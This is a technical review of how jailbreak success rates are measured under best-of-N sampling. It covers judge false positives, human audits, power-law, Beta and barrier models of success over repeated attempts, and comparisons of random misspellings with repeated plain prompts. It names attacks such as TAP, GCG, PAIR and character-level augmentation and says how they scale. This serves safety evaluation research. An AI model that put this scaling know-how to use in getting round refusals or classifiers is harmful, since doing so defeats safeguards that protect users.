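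*A Red-Team Study of Anthropic Fable 5 & Opus 4.8 Models* (2026), an outside study, tested recent Claude models on a much larger set of 7,826 harmful requests. It covers hundreds of thousands of attempts, and a panel of three judge models checked every apparent success. Fixed ways of disguising a request almost never worked, and most of the remaining successes came from attacks that adapt to the model's replies.

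The failure of fixed disguises is encouraging, but the models may respond differently to random augmentation, which can produce a new version of a request for every attempt instead of always changing it in the same way. On the older models that Coalson and Hong tested, removing all the vowels rarely helped the attack, but trying thousands of random variants usually did.

When the adaptive attacks in the study succeeded, they mostly did so early. One of them, TAP, has a language model generate several rewordings of a request and develop the most promising ones. More than half of its successes against both Fable 5 and Fable 5.1 came at the first step, and new successes were far fewer by the third. *A Red-Team Study of Anthropic Fable 5 & Opus 4.8 Models* concludes that further steps have diminishing returns and that the models' deeper refusal behaviour is stable. That may be true for this kind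 of search, but a search of only a few steps can't detect very rare failures.

Anthropic released Fable 5.2 in November 2026 and considers its safeguards as robust as those of Fable 5.1, according to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026). No published test appears to have sent thousands of random variants of each harmful request to this model or any other leading model released in 2026. The high success rates from 2024 may therefore be far out of date, but the newer refusal rates can't confirm that because they don't measure how often attacks succeed over thousands of attempts.

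Nguyen and colleagues recommend that researchers compare attacks using the same number of responses and report how failures accumulate over repeated attempts. In their experiments, changing the number and arrangement of attempts reversed the ranking of a rewriting attack and the role-play attack DeepInception. Developers could follow this advice for random variation at modest cost, since Hughes and colleagues' full runs cost between $321 and $3,428 per commercial model. A developer who tested the model without its classifiers would learn how much of the protection comes from training.

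## How judge errors change results over many attempts

A success rate over many attempts depends heavily on the judge's accuracy. A request usually counts as a success if the judge marks even one answer as compliant, so each extra attempt is another chance for the judge to mistake a refusal for compliance.

Suppose a model refuses every request, but the judge wrongly marks 0.5% of refusals as compliance. With one attempt, each request has a 0.5% chance of counting as a successful attack. If the judge's mistakes are independent, that chance rises to 11.8% with 25 attempts (1 − 0.995²⁵), 39% with 100 and 99.3% with 1,000.

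Missed successes matter less as the number of attempts grows. A judge that overlooks half of all compliant answers makes an attack seem to need more attempts, but if a request gets ten compliant answers, the chance that the judge misses all ten is only about 1 in 1,000.

False positives can also make a good defence look mediocre. Suppose a defence cuts the per-attempt success rate from 1% to zero. The true ASR@25 falls from 22.2% to zero, but the rate measured with the same judge would fall from 31.4% to 11.8%. As a model gets safer, a larger share of the judge's flags are mistakes. If a model complies in 20% of attempts, 98% of this judge's flags are correct, but if it complies in 0.1% of attempts, only 17% are. A judge that works well on an undefended model may therefore be unreliable on the defended version.

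### Requiring more than one flag

Vega and colleagues reduced false positives by counting a request as a success only if the judge flagged more than a set share of its 25 answers. A threshold of 0% requires at least one flag, 4% at least two, and 8% at least three.

To set the thresholds, three of the researchers labelled 1,220 cases by hand. Each case was a request with its answers, and they marked whether any answer complied. For each kind of augmentation, they chose the threshold with the lowest average of the false positive rate (the share of cases without a compliant answer that were counted as successes) and the false negative rate (the share of cases with a compliant answer that were not counted as successes).

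| Kind of prompt | Flags required | False positives, one flag enough | False positives, chosen threshold | Missed successes, one flag enough | Missed successes, chosen threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 1 | 2.4% | 2.4% | 7.8% | 7.8% |
| String after | 1 | 12.5% | 12.5% | 2.7% | 2.7% |
| String before | 1 | 5.5% | 5.5% | 4.4% | 4.4% |
| String inside | 3 | 12.9% | 6.5% | 5.1% | 10.2% |
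| Character editing | 3 | 19.7% | 4.9% | 0.0% | 10.2% |
| Character insertion | 2 | 15.6% | 7.3% | 2.5% | 10.0% |
| Character deletion | 2 | 17.3% | 10.7% | 6.7% | 7.8% |

When a single flag counted as a success, character editing had eight times the false positive rate of plain prompts, so some of its apparent advantage would have come from the judge's errors. The threshold removed most of these errors but also missed about a tenth of the real successes. Without it, the character-level success rate against Mistral with circuit breaking would have been 44.2% instead of 33.2%.

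The error rates are rough estimates. If the 1,220 labels were split evenly among the seven kinds of prompt, each kind would have about 174, so some of the rates must be based on only a few mistakes.

This kind of threshold also doesn't suit much longer attacks. If a model complies with a request once in 1,000 attempts, 10,000 attempts will produce about ten compliant answers, which is plenty for an attacker but far below 8% of the total. For long attacks, people need to check the flagged answers.

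### Human audits of the flags

Biroli compared two judges on the same 4 million answers from Qwen 2.5 3B, an open chat model. The answers came from 10,000 noisy variants of each of 400 harmful requests. He then labelled 500 answers by hand without seeing the judges' verdicts, counting an answer as harmful if it gave any of the requested content, even in a degraded form. By this standard, 14% of the answers flagged by Granite Guardian, a small safety classifier, were harmful. The share was 79% for answers flagged by the HarmBench classifier and 88% for answers flagged by both.

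The choice of judge changed which requests seemed safe. With Granite as the judge, all 400 requests succeeded at least once, but with HarmBench, five never did. For 39 requests, the two judges never flagged the same answer.

Granite's mistakes were concentrated on particular requests. On the 20 hardest requests, only 2 of the 97 labelled answers flagged by Granite alone were harmful, and its false positive rate was about 1.4% per answer. At that rate, a request that the model always refuses would have a 76% chance of at least one false success within 100 attempts. Subtracting the average error rate from every request's success rate would not solve this, because the errors are most common on the requests with the fewest real successes.

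The stricter judge, HarmBench, missed more harmful answers. Of the harmful answers that at least one judge flagged, HarmBench caught 30% and Granite caught 85%. Of the 96 labelled answers that neither judge had flagged, 3 were harmful. At that rate, the 3.8 million answers that neither judge flagged would include about 119,000 harmful ones, roughly four times as many as the judges caught between them. This estimate is very uncertain because it is based on only three harmful answers, but it shows that a judge with few false positives can still greatly underestimate the per-attempt success rate.

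*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) covers more attacks and models. People labelled 6,642 answers that an automatic judge had flagged, and rated 1,437 (22%) of them harmful. (The paper's text swaps the percentages for harmful and harmless answers.) Four other judges did little better than chance at telling the harmful answers from the harmless ones. The sample left out all the refusals that the first judge had recognized, so this result does not show that judges do as badly in ordinary use. But the test is relevant to best-of-N attacks, where any refusal that looks like compliance can decide the result.

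In one comparison, the best-of-N attack had the highest success rate before correction and the lowest after each attack's rate was multiplied by the share of its flags that were correct. This correction is probably too severe for requests with many flags. If 22% of flags are correct and the errors are independent, a request with one flag has a 22% chance of being a real success, but a request with ten has a 92% chance. *A Coin Flip for Safety* therefore recommends collecting several flagged answers per request instead of stopping at the first.

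Combining judges helps less than one might expect. In Biroli's audit, agreement between two judges was a good sign that an answer was harmful. But in *A Coin Flip for Safety*, judges were sometimes wrong even when they agreed almost unanimously, which suggests that they share some weaknesses.

Judges may also misread the gibberish that circuit breaking can produce in place of harmful answers. *A Coin Flip for Safety* did not test this, but Beyer, Xhonneux and colleagues (2025), in *LLM-Safety Evaluations Lack Robustness*, cite Hughes and colleagues, whose judge made more false positives on circuit-breaking models than on others. Automatic judging alone could therefore make circuit breaking look weaker than it is. Beyer and colleagues recommend checking about 100 answers by hand for every new attack or defence, and screening the flagged answers whenever an attack makes many attempts.

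### Compliance and usable harm

An answer can be correctly judged compliant without being able to help anyone do harm. The judge that Vega and colleagues used agrees well with people about whether a model fulfilled a request. But *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues, 2025) found that it also counted an essentially harmless reply to a request for hate speech as compliance. The labellers for *A Coin Flip for Safety* could also rate an answer as harmful if the model tried to comply but got the facts wrong.

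Zhang and colleagues graded successful answers on three levels, according to whether they only alluded to the harmful task, described it in general terms, or gave specific, usable details. The answers came from a different repeated attack, which hides the request in a structured format, against a defence that has the model assess each request before answering. The table shows how many of 100 requests succeeded within 100 attempts.

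| Model | Any success | At least one answer with usable details |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 67 | 24 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 22 | 8 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 15 | 1 |

About a third of the successes on Llama and Qwen met the stricter standard. The proportion could be quite different for random misspellings, which leave the request unchanged. In one example from Vega and colleagues, a request for an insulting social media comment, with random character edits, produced a direct insult. PAIR's rewording produced something closer to constructive criticism, and DeepInception's role-play produced a story outline with no insult. The judge counted all three as successes. One example can't establish a pattern, but it shows how a simple count could overstate the harm from random augmentation in absolute terms and still understate it relative to other attacks.

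### Checking that the attempts differ

Software can also repeat the same attempt without anyone noticing. If the prompt, random seed and decoding settings are all fixed, 100 requests to the model count as only one attempt. ASR@100 is then close to the single-attempt rate, which makes the model look safer than it is.

Zhang and colleagues found this fault in their own experiment. One of their attacks used a fixed prompt at temperature 0, so the answers differed only through small variations in server processing. Each answer looked normal on its own. They raised the temperature to 1 and reran all the experiments.

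As a simple check, they recommend counting the distinct answers to each request, taking the median across requests, and dividing it by the number of attempts. A result near 1 means that almost every answer was different, and their corrected experiments scored between 0.97 and 1.00. A low score can have an innocent explanation, such as a filter that blocks every attempt with the same message, so it should prompt an investigation rather than automatically invalidate the test.

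A high score doesn't prove that the attempts are independent, since a model can word the same refusal in 100 different ways. The check also doesn't detect judge errors. Varied refusals may produce more false positives than identical ones, because a judge that always gives the same text the same verdict has more chances to make a mistake when the wording varies.

### Small test sets and single training runs

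Even with a perfect judge, an attack's success rate would remain considerably uncertain. Beyer and colleagues note that most sets of harmful requests contain only 100 to 500 prompts, and researchers often use fewer. If an attack succeeds on 75 of 150 requests, the 95% confidence interval for its success rate runs from 41.7% to 58.3%. Sending each request more times gives a better estimate for those requests, but it doesn't make them more representative of all harmful requests.

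Technical choices that seem minor add to the uncertainty. When Beyer and colleagues tested GCG against Llama 3.1 8B, the success rate ranged from 71% to 85% across reasonable choices of prompt format, numerical precision and attack string filtering. Removing the system message reduced it to 47%. They also compared two widely used judges on more than 5 million answers, and the measured success rates differed by up to 25% for particular attacks and 24% for particular models.

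Results also vary between training runs. Fraser and colleagues fine-tuned a small Llama model five times on the same ordinary, harmless data, changing only the random seed. After four passes through the data, the share of harmful requests that the model fulfilled ranged from 73% to 82%. They were not training a defence, but defences are also trained by fine-tuning. Most of the comparisons between defences use only one trained copy of each, so a difference of a few points could disappear if someone trained them again.

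### Which earlier results could be artefacts

The error rates from Vega and colleagues' labels allow a rough correction of their main results:

true rate ≈ (measured rate − false positive rate) ÷ (1 − false positive rate − missed-success rate)

For Mistral with circuit breaking, the corrected rates are about 12% on plain prompts and 31% on character-level variants, close to the published 13.5% and 33.2%. For R2D2, the corrected rates are about 66% and 83%, so the gap remains for both models. For Llama 3 with circuit breaking, the published rates of 9.4% and 16.0% become about 8% and 10%. Judge errors could explain most of the published gap, and the remaining two points are too small to establish a difference.

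The correction applies the same error rates to every model, which can't be quite right. It gives an impossible rate of 107% for Zephyr with character editing. The Llama 3 result is therefore doubtful, but the correction doesn't prove that the gap is an artefact.

R2D2 was also weaker against short suffixes when measured by the share of individual answers that the judge flagged, which fell from 33.0% at five characters to 4.6% at 25 and 3.2% at 50. This share does not accumulate judge errors over attempts, so the weakness is not an artefact of counting a prompt as a success if any attempt succeeds.

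Judge errors are also unlikely to explain the high success rates that Hughes and colleagues measured over 10,000 attempts, because people reviewed every flagged answer. If anything, the review made some of the rates too low. With 159 requests, the 52% success rate against circuit breaking has a margin of error of about eight points, so it is still far below the 94% for the undefended model. Partial answers counted as successes, so it is unclear how many of the successes would have been useful to an attacker.

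Small success rates over thousands of attempts are much less reliable. Coalson and Hong reported a 14% attack success rate against Llama 2 with fail-closed alignment after 7,200 variants. A judge that mistook one refusal in 48,000 for a success would produce that rate even if every attack failed. If the test set had 50 requests, as the published percentages suggest, the 95% interval would also run from about 6% to 27%, so the ranking of the better defences is uncertain. The fall from 98% without a defence to 14% is too large for sampling error to explain. Judge errors could explain it only if the judge mistook the original model's refusals for successes far more often than the defended model's.

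Hu and colleagues found no successful attacks against DAT in their test. False positives cannot explain this result, since they can only raise the measured success rate. With 100 requests, the result is still compatible with a true success rate of up to 3.6%.

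## Statistical models of success over repeated attempts

Trying every harmful request 10,000 times takes a lot of compute, so researchers have looked for formulas that predict ASR@N from fewer attempts. Researchers can also use these formulas to compare defences in more detail than a single success rate allows, because the formulas describe both how often a model fails on average and how much its failure rate varies between requests.

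### From one request to a test set

If each attempt at a request succeeds independently with probability *p*, the chance that all N attempts fail is (1 − *p*)ᴺ. This chance falls exponentially as N grows. For *p* = 1%, it is 37% after 100 attempts and 0.004% after 1,000.

Requests in a test set have different values of *p*, and ASR@N is the average of 1 − (1 − *p*)ᴺ over all of them. Putting the average *p* into the formula overestimates ASR@N. With 25-character random suffixes, 4.6% of attempts against R2D2 succeeded. If every request had that success rate, at least one of 25 attempts would succeed for 1 − 0.954²⁵, or 69%, of requests. Vega and colleagues measured 25.5%, so a minority of requests must account for most of the successes. For the requests with at least one success, the average rate was about 18% per attempt (4.6/25.5), or four to five successes in 25.

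Success rates also vary between requests in models without an added defence. In Zhang and colleagues' test of Gemma 2 9B, 4.3% of attempts succeeded. If every request had been equally likely to succeed, ASR@100 would have been 99%, but the measured rate was 62%. For a given average *p*, differences between requests always lower ASR@N, because repeated successes on an easy request count only once.

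Differences between requests also change how ASR@N grows. Schaeffer and colleagues reanalysed the data from the 10,000-attempt attacks one request at a time. For each request, the chance that every attempt fails dropped exponentially with the number of attempts, as the formula predicts, but the average over all requests dropped much more slowly. Easy requests succeed early, so the ones that remain are increasingly those with a tiny *p*, and each further attempt adds fewer successes.

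Suppose *p* is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. The average chance that all N attempts fail is then 1/(N + 1), which is 1% after 99 attempts and 0.1% after 999. Each tenfold reduction in this chance takes about ten times as many attempts. This is a power law, in which a quantity is proportional to a fixed power of N.

Schaeffer and colleagues proved that, under mild conditions, the share of requests still unbroken after *N* attempts falls as N⁻ᵇ only if the density of requests with single-attempt success probability *p* is proportional to *p*ᵇ⁻¹ near *p* = 0. The growth of ASR@N over thousands of attempts therefore depends almost entirely on the most resistant requests, and a single-attempt test gives practically no information about them.

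### The power law

For most of the models that Hughes and colleagues attacked, the growth in success was close to

−log(ASR) = *a*N⁻ᵇ

where log is the natural logarithm and ASR is the rate after N attempts. With logarithmic scales on both axes, −log(ASR) against N is a straight line. Its height depends on *a* (the intercept) and its steepness on *b* (the slope). The quantity −log(ASR) is 0 when every request has succeeded, so a smaller *a* means more successes at every N, and a larger *b* means that extra attempts help the attacker more.

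Attack success rates (ASR) for Claude 3.5 Sonnet fit this law well. They were 41.2%, 62.7% and 78.0% after 100, 1,000 and 10,000 attempts, giving −log(ASR) values of 0.89, 0.47 and 0.25. Each tenfold increase in attempts divides the value by about 1.9, so *b* is about 0.28. Extrapolating from the first two rates gives 78.2% for the third.

In a more systematic check, Hughes and colleagues fitted the law to the first 1,000 attempts and forecast the success rate at 10,000. The average error for text was 4.4 percentage points. For images and audio, the average errors at 7,200 attempts were 6.3 and 2.5 points. The forecasts were consistently too low for the models with the highest final success rates.

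The paper describes the slope as similar for many models and the intercept as varying widely. In its text results, the slopes are only loosely similar. Between 1,000 and 10,000 attempts, the slope *b* works out at 0.24 for Gemini 1.5 Pro and 0.49 for GPT-4o mini, so making ten times as many attempts divides −log(ASR) by 1.7 for Gemini 1.5 Pro and by 3.1 for GPT-4o mini.

The success rate against Llama 3 8B rose faster than any power law. Schaeffer and colleagues attribute this to the absence of very resistant requests, since every request succeeded within the attempt limit. They also suspect that power laws appear partly because benchmark designers choose problems with a wide spread of difficulty and researchers pay more attention to results that form a neat pattern.

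### The Beta model

A power law describes the curve but not the requests behind it. Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, start from the requests and assume that *p* follows a Beta distribution, a flexible family of distributions between 0 and 1. Its density is

*p*^(α−1) × (1 − *p*)^(β−1) ÷ B(α, β)

where B(α, β) = Γ(α)Γ(β)/Γ(α + β) makes the total probability 1. The gamma function, Γ, extends the factorial to fractions, with Γ(*n*) = (*n* − 1)! for whole numbers. The average per-attempt success rate is α/(α + β). When α is below 1, the density rises steeply towards *p* = 0, and a smaller α puts more requests very close to zero.

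The average chance that all N attempts fail comes from multiplying this density by (1 − *p*)ᴺ and integrating over *p*. The extra factor only raises the power of (1 − *p*), so the integral is another Beta function:

1 − ASR@N = B(α, β + N) ÷ B(α, β) = [Γ(α + β)/Γ(β)] × [Γ(β + N)/Γ(α + β + N)]

For large N, the second bracket is close to N^(−α), which gives

ASR@N ≈ 1 − [Γ(α + β)/Γ(β)] × N^(−α)

The unbroken share therefore follows a power law with slope α. When ASR is close to 1, −log(ASR) is almost equal to 1 − ASR, so this is the law of Hughes and colleagues with *b* = α and *a* = Γ(α + β)/Γ(β). At lower success rates the two slopes differ. (One passage by Feng and colleagues associates a small α with fast growth, but their formula gives the opposite.)

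They tested the statistical model on the same 159 HarmBench requests, with 10,000 attempts at each. They fitted α and β to 100 of those attempts, drawn at random, and forecast ASR@1,000. The table shows the results for random text augmentation. The two judges were the HarmBench classifier and GPT-4.1 mini, which was also one of the two models under attack.

| Model | Judge | α | β | Average success per attempt, from the fit | ASR@1,000, forecast | ASR@1,000, measured |
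|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 mini | HarmBench | 0.37 | 2.14 | 14.7% | 89.4% | 92.6% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | GPT-4.1 mini | 0.31 | 2.10 | 12.9% | 82.5% | 88.6% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | HarmBench | 0.81 | 14.31 | 5.4% | 96.4% | 97.6% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | GPT-4.1 mini | 0.54 | 16.16 | 3.2% | 88.9% | 88.0% |

An average attempt was nearly three times as likely to succeed against GPT-4.1 mini as against Llama, according to the HarmBench judge, but after 1,000 attempts more requests had succeeded against Llama. The fitted curves cross at about 50 attempts. Many requests succeed easily against GPT-4.1 mini, but a fair number are very hard. Against Llama, most requests are moderately hard, and nearly all succeed within 1,000 attempts.

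Switching judges lowered Llama's α from 0.81 to 0.54, about as large a change as one might hope for from a defence. Comparing slopes therefore requires using the same judge throughout.

The average forecasting error in these four cases was 2.8 percentage points. A simpler method, which takes each request's observed success rate as its true *p*, had an average error of 19 points. That method gives a request with no successes in 100 attempts a success rate of zero, although its true rate might be 1 in 500. The Beta model uses the other requests to estimate how many requests are likely to have such low success rates.

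Feng and colleagues also tried two attacks that use trained models to write suffixes or reword requests. Nine of all 12 combinations of attack, model and judge passed a test of whether the Beta distribution fitted the data. The failures mostly had too many requests with success rates near 0% or 100%. Forecasts were still fairly accurate in those cases, so a good forecast isn't strong evidence that the assumed distribution is right.

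The basic model also implies that every request eventually succeeds. If a share π of requests can never succeed, for example because a filter always blocks them, and the rest follow the formula, ASR@N levels off at 1 − π. A finite test can't distinguish an impossible request from one that succeeds once in a million attempts, so forecasts far beyond the tested range depend on an untestable assumption about π.

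### Two defences with the same single-attempt rate

A defence can improve a model by raising β or lowering α. Suppose the undefended model has α = 0.4 and β = 4, which gives an average success rate of 9.1% per attempt. One defence raises β to 20, and another lowers α to 0.08. Both reduce the average to 2.0%. The table gives ASR@N from the Beta model.

| | 1 attempt | 25 | 100 | 1,000 | 10,000 | Requests with *p* below 1 in 10,000 |
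|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No defence (α = 0.4, β = 4) | 9.1% | 56% | 74% | 89% | 96% | 5% |
| β raised to 20 | 2.0% | 28% | 51% | 79% | 92% | 9% |
| α lowered to 0.08 | 2.0% | 15% | 24% | 36% | 47% | 55% |

A single-attempt test cannot tell these defences apart, but after 1,000 attempts one has a success rate of 79% and the other 36%.

Raising β from 4 to 20 has nearly the same effect as dividing every small *p* by five, so an attacker can restore the 89% success rate with about five times as many attempts, or 5,300. On a log-log plot of the unbroken share against N, this defence moves the line up without changing its slope. Lowering α flattens the line, because more than half of the requests become almost impossible to break. Reaching 89% would then take about five trillion attempts under this model. That figure is only illustrative, because it assumes that the distribution keeps its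 shape down to success rates too low for any experiment to measure. It still shows that changing the slope can protect a model far more than moving the line up.

The lower-α defence leaves a few requests that succeed easily, so it is not better for every request. If those few are the most dangerous, the low average success rate is not very reassuring. The statistical model counts all requests as equally harmful.

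The curves fitted by Hughes and colleagues suggest that circuit breaking changes the slope somewhat, which Hughes has called some evidence of more than a shift in the intercept. He contrasted it with adversarial training against many-shot jailbreaking, which left the slope for that attack unchanged. If he is right, circuit breaking has made some requests much more resistant, rather than only multiplying the number of attempts an attacker needs.

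The comparison is shaky because it needs a slope for undefended Llama 3, which did not follow a power law. Its curve steepened and then levelled off after human reviewers rejected some of the judge's flags, so the slope depends on which part of the curve one fits. Circuit breaking also changed which requests were hardest, but this does not establish a change in slope either, because a defence could change the order of difficulty without changing the overall distribution of *p*.

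A rough calculation suggests that success rates over the first 100 attempts would be a better test of whether a defence raises β or lowers α, provided that the defended and undefended models face the same alterations and judge. The calculation uses the HarmBench-judge fit for Llama 3.1 8B (α = 0.81, β = 14.3) as the undefended model. A defence that only raised β would have to divide the per-attempt success rates by nearly 500 to bring ASR@10,000 down to the 52% measured for circuit breaking, and only about 1% of requests would then succeed within 100 attempts. Lowering α alone, to 0.11, would also give 52% at 10,000 attempts, but about 21% of requests would succeed within the first 100.

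Attacks on some defended models succeed too rarely for a fitted slope to be meaningful. Against Gemma 2 2B with DeepRefusal, the success rate of Coalson and Hong's best-of-N attack rose from 1.3% after 1,200 variants to 8.0% after 7,200. The rate grew about sixfold with six times as many attempts and shows no sign of levelling off yet. This is expected if nearly all the successes came from requests with a *p* well below 1 in 7,200, for which the chance of at least one success is approximately N*p*. But 8% probably represents only four requests, so one more or fewer would change the rate by about two percentage points.

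### A crossover to exponential growth

The power law requires some requests with a *p* arbitrarily close to zero. If an attack is strong enough to give every request at least some minimum chance, the hardest requests will also fall quickly. Halder, Banerjee and Pehlevan (2026), in *Jailbreak Scaling Laws for Large Language Models*, combine the two cases in one formula:

1 − ASR@N ≈ C × e^(−μN) × N^(−ν)

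Here C is a constant, μ equals −log(1 − *p*min), where *p*min is the lowest per-attempt success rate of any request, and ν depends on how many requests have success rates close to *p*min. If *p*min is zero, μ is also zero and only the power law remains. If *p*min is 1%, μ is about 0.01. The exponential factor then makes little difference over the first ten attempts, but after 1,000 it is so small that almost every request has succeeded at least once.

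Halder and colleagues saw polynomial growth without optimised attack strings and exponential growth when they added them to the requests. They generated the strings with GCG and with AutoDAN, which produces less conspicuous text than GCG. In one example with Llama 3.2 3B, most requests had almost no chance of success on their own, but with a GCG string even the most resistant ones succeeded in about 10% of attempts. Longer strings tended to increase both μ and ν. For a stronger commercial GPT model, growth stayed close to a power law even under attack.

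They also built a theoretical model based on spin-glass physics, which describes magnets with disordered interactions. In this model, an attack string acts like a magnetic field that pulls the system towards unsafe answers. A weak field changes the exponent of the power law, while a strong one produces exponential growth. The simpler argument about *p*min does not depend on this physics.

None of these experiments used random augmentation, so they don't show that enough typing errors will produce exponential growth. The steep curve for Llama 3 8B under random augmentation fits the same explanation, since the test set seems to have contained no very resistant requests for that model.

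Biroli objects that the crossover could come from the size of the data set. In a finite test set, the request with the lowest *p* accounts for most of the remaining failures after roughly 1/*p* attempts, and the chance that every attempt on it has failed falls exponentially. Every finite test set must therefore show exponential growth eventually, unless a request has a *p* of exactly zero. A larger set would probably include harder requests and so extend the slower growth to a larger N.

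He checked this by drawing random subsets from 400 requests that he had attacked with 10,000 noisy variants each. Every subset followed the overall curve until its hardest request dominated, and the break came later in larger subsets. This is good evidence for his explanation in his own data, where the attack was mostly random noise added to the embeddings, but it doesn't rule out a real minimum under an optimised string. Testing for one would require repeating the GCG attack on increasingly large test sets to see whether the break moves.

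Judge errors can also create a false minimum, because false positives make *p* appear to be above zero even for a request that the model always refuses. In Biroli's results for Qwen 2.5 3B, the exponential part of the curve began at about 100 attempts with Granite Guardian as the judge. Nearly all of Granite's flags on the 20 hardest requests were false, so that part of the curve mostly reflects the judge's errors. With the stricter HarmBench judge, the exponential part begins at about 20,000 attempts in the fitted model, beyond the end of the test.

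### A slope that keeps changing

Biroli also disputes the power law itself. He measured the local slope, meaning the slope of the unbroken share at a particular N. For Qwen 2.5 7B Instruct with Granite as the judge, it was 0.33 at 30 attempts, 0.63 at 300 and 0.89 at 3,000. With HarmBench, it rose from 0.13 to 0.65 over the same range. At each of these points, no single request accounted for more than half of the remaining failures, so the hardest request alone does not explain the increase.

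Part of the disagreement comes from the choice of measure. For Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the slope of −log(ASR) is about the same from 100 to 1,000 attempts as from 1,000 to 10,000, but the slope of the share of requests still unbroken rises from 0.20 to 0.23 across those ranges. The Beta model also predicts that the slope rises at first and settles at α only once N is much larger than β. The increase in Qwen's slope at high N is harder to dismiss, because most requests had succeeded by then, according to Granite, and the two measures nearly coincide at high success rates.

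When the slope rises, a power law fitted to a short test will underestimate success in a long one. This is consistent with the forecasts by Hughes and colleagues, which were too low for the most vulnerable models. Feng and colleagues also report that their errors are more often underestimates than overestimates.

### The barrier model

To explain the changing slope, Biroli borrowed an idea from physics and chemistry, in which a system has to cross an energy barrier to get from one state to another. For a given request and a given random variant of it, he writes the chance that one answer is unsafe as

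*p* = e^(−*s* − *h*/T)

with a maximum of 1. The term *s* stands for baseline safety and is the same for every variant of the request. The term *h* is an extra barrier that changes at random from one variant to the next, and T is the decoding temperature. Within each request, *h* follows an exponential distribution with mean *m*. A request's average success rate over all its variants is then approximately

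e^(−*s*) ÷ (1 + *m*/T)

Five numbers describe the test set: the average and spread of *s*, the average and spread of the logarithm of 1/*m*, and the correlation between the two. The resulting average rates roughly follow a log-normal distribution, so their logarithms roughly follow a bell curve. This distribution has fewer requests extremely close to *p* = 0 than a Beta distribution, so the share of unbroken requests falls increasingly steeply on a log-log plot.

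If *h* hardly varies, all variants of a request have about the same chance of success, and resending one variant works nearly as well as making new ones. If *h* varies a lot, a few variants succeed often and most almost never do. An ordinary best-of-N test takes one answer per variant, so its ASR@N depends only on each request's average success rate and cannot separate the two terms. Biroli therefore drew 300 answers to each of 100 variants per request in his main experiments.

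The next table splits the typical success rate at temperature 1 into the two factors, calculated from his fitted averages. Because requests vary around the average, the product of the factors differs slightly from the last column, which comes from the fitted mean barriers.

| Model | Success rate with baseline safety alone | Share left after the variable barrier | Typical success rate per attempt |
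|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 7B, base | 57% | 88% | 49% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B Instruct | 12% | 11% | 1.2% |
| Qwen 2.5 3B Instruct | 16% | 29% | 4.6% |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 63% | 12% | 6.4% |
| Gemma 2 9B Instruct | 7% | 71% | 4.8% |

Llama and Gemma have fairly similar typical rates, but nearly all of Gemma's protection is in the baseline term, which applies to every variant. Llama's protection is mostly in the variable term, so the outcome depends heavily on which variant the attacker draws. The instruct version of Qwen 2.5 7B is better protected than the base version in both terms.

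Tests at different temperatures support keeping the formula's two terms separate. In the formula, temperature affects only *h*. Biroli fitted the model at temperature 1 and used it to predict results at four other temperatures, from 0.5 to 1.5. Its errors were a seventh to a quarter of those from a version in which temperature affected both terms.

The barrier model also forecast long attacks well. Fitted to 100 variants, it predicted the share of requests still unbroken after up to 10,000 variants with a typical error of about 23% on each of the two Qwen instruct models, using Granite's labels. The Beta model was typically off by a factor of 1.6 on the 3B model and 1.9 on the 7B, though on the 3B its forecasts were as accurate as the barrier model's up to about 300 attempts. But the barrier model's forecast used 30,000 answers per request, three times as many as the attack it predicted.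 The Beta model is more practical for a developer who wants a forecast over a tenfold range that takes little compute. The barrier model's extra accuracy matters mainly for much longer attacks or for studying its two terms.

### Noise levels and comparisons between models

The fitted values do not show which of these models is safer, because Biroli tested most of them with different amounts of noise. For each instruct model, Biroli increased the noise until the median request succeeded in about 1 to 5% of attempts. The resulting standard deviations of the noise were 0.015 for Llama, 0.038 for Qwen 7B, 0.048 for Qwen 3B and 0.080 for Gemma. Equal noise would not have been a fair test either, because the scale of the embeddings differs between model families.

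Small changes in noise had large effects. The median success rate for Llama was zero at a noise level of 0.013 and 18% at 0.017. For Qwen 3B, halving the noise from 0.048 to 0.024 reduced the typical success rate from about 5% to 0.1% and tripled the fitted baseline term *s*, from 1.66 to 5.00. The "baseline safety" that *s* measures is therefore specific to the kind and amount of noise, since a safety level independent of the attack should have stayed about the same.

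The two versions of Qwen 2.5 7B are the exception. Both were tested with noise of 0.038, so a difference in noise does not explain the large gap between them.

Switching from embedding noise to character-level changes also altered the fitted values for Qwen 3B. The same five-number model still reproduced the results, with an average error of 1.7 percentage points in ASR. This is the most direct evidence that the five-number model applies to misspelled prompts, but the evidence comes from one small language model and 100 requests.

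Neither Feng and colleagues nor Biroli fitted their statistical models to results from language models with circuit breaking, R2D2 or any other added defence. A study that did so would need to apply the same prompt alterations, at the same strength, before and after the defence training. It would also need to count the successes for each request, so the attack could not stop at the first one.

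## Experiments that separate the causes

A best-of-N attack combines altered spelling with many attempts, so to isolate the effect of the spelling, researchers have to give the unaltered prompt the same number of attempts.

### Altered prompts against repeated plain prompts

Hughes and colleagues sent each of their 159 requests to commercial models 500 times in plain wording at temperature 1. When they used 500 altered prompts per request instead, about 24% of requests succeeded on Gemini 1.5 Pro, 57% on Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 66% on GPT-4o. Gemini's rate was 3.5 times its rate for plain prompts. The ratios for the other two models were 22 and 3.5, but it is unclear which belongs to which because the text seems to have swapped their names. Either way, plain repetition succeeded on between 3% and 19% of requests. The advantage of altered prompts grew with the number of attempts.

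Vega and colleagues found something quite different on small open models. They repeated the plain prompt 25 times at temperatures 0.7 and 1, and this alone often did as well as 25 altered prompts or better. The table gives their results at temperature 1. (One caption describes the plain rates as single attempts, but the method section defines them over 25.)

| Model | Plain, one greedy attempt | Plain, 25 attempts | String after, 25 attempts | Character-level, 25 attempts, two or three flags needed | Character-level, 25 attempts, one flag enough |
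|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 15.1% | 26.0% | 22.7% | 30.4% | 40.7% |
| Llama 3 8B | 23.6% | 44.9% | 33.3% | 44.6% | 54.9% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 14.0% | 34.0% | 16.9% | 20.6% | 27.7% |
| Phi 3 Small | 16.7% | 40.0% | 30.0% | 43.8% | 60.0% |
| Qwen 2 7B | 46.7% | 77.3% | 66.0% | 73.8% | 81.5% |
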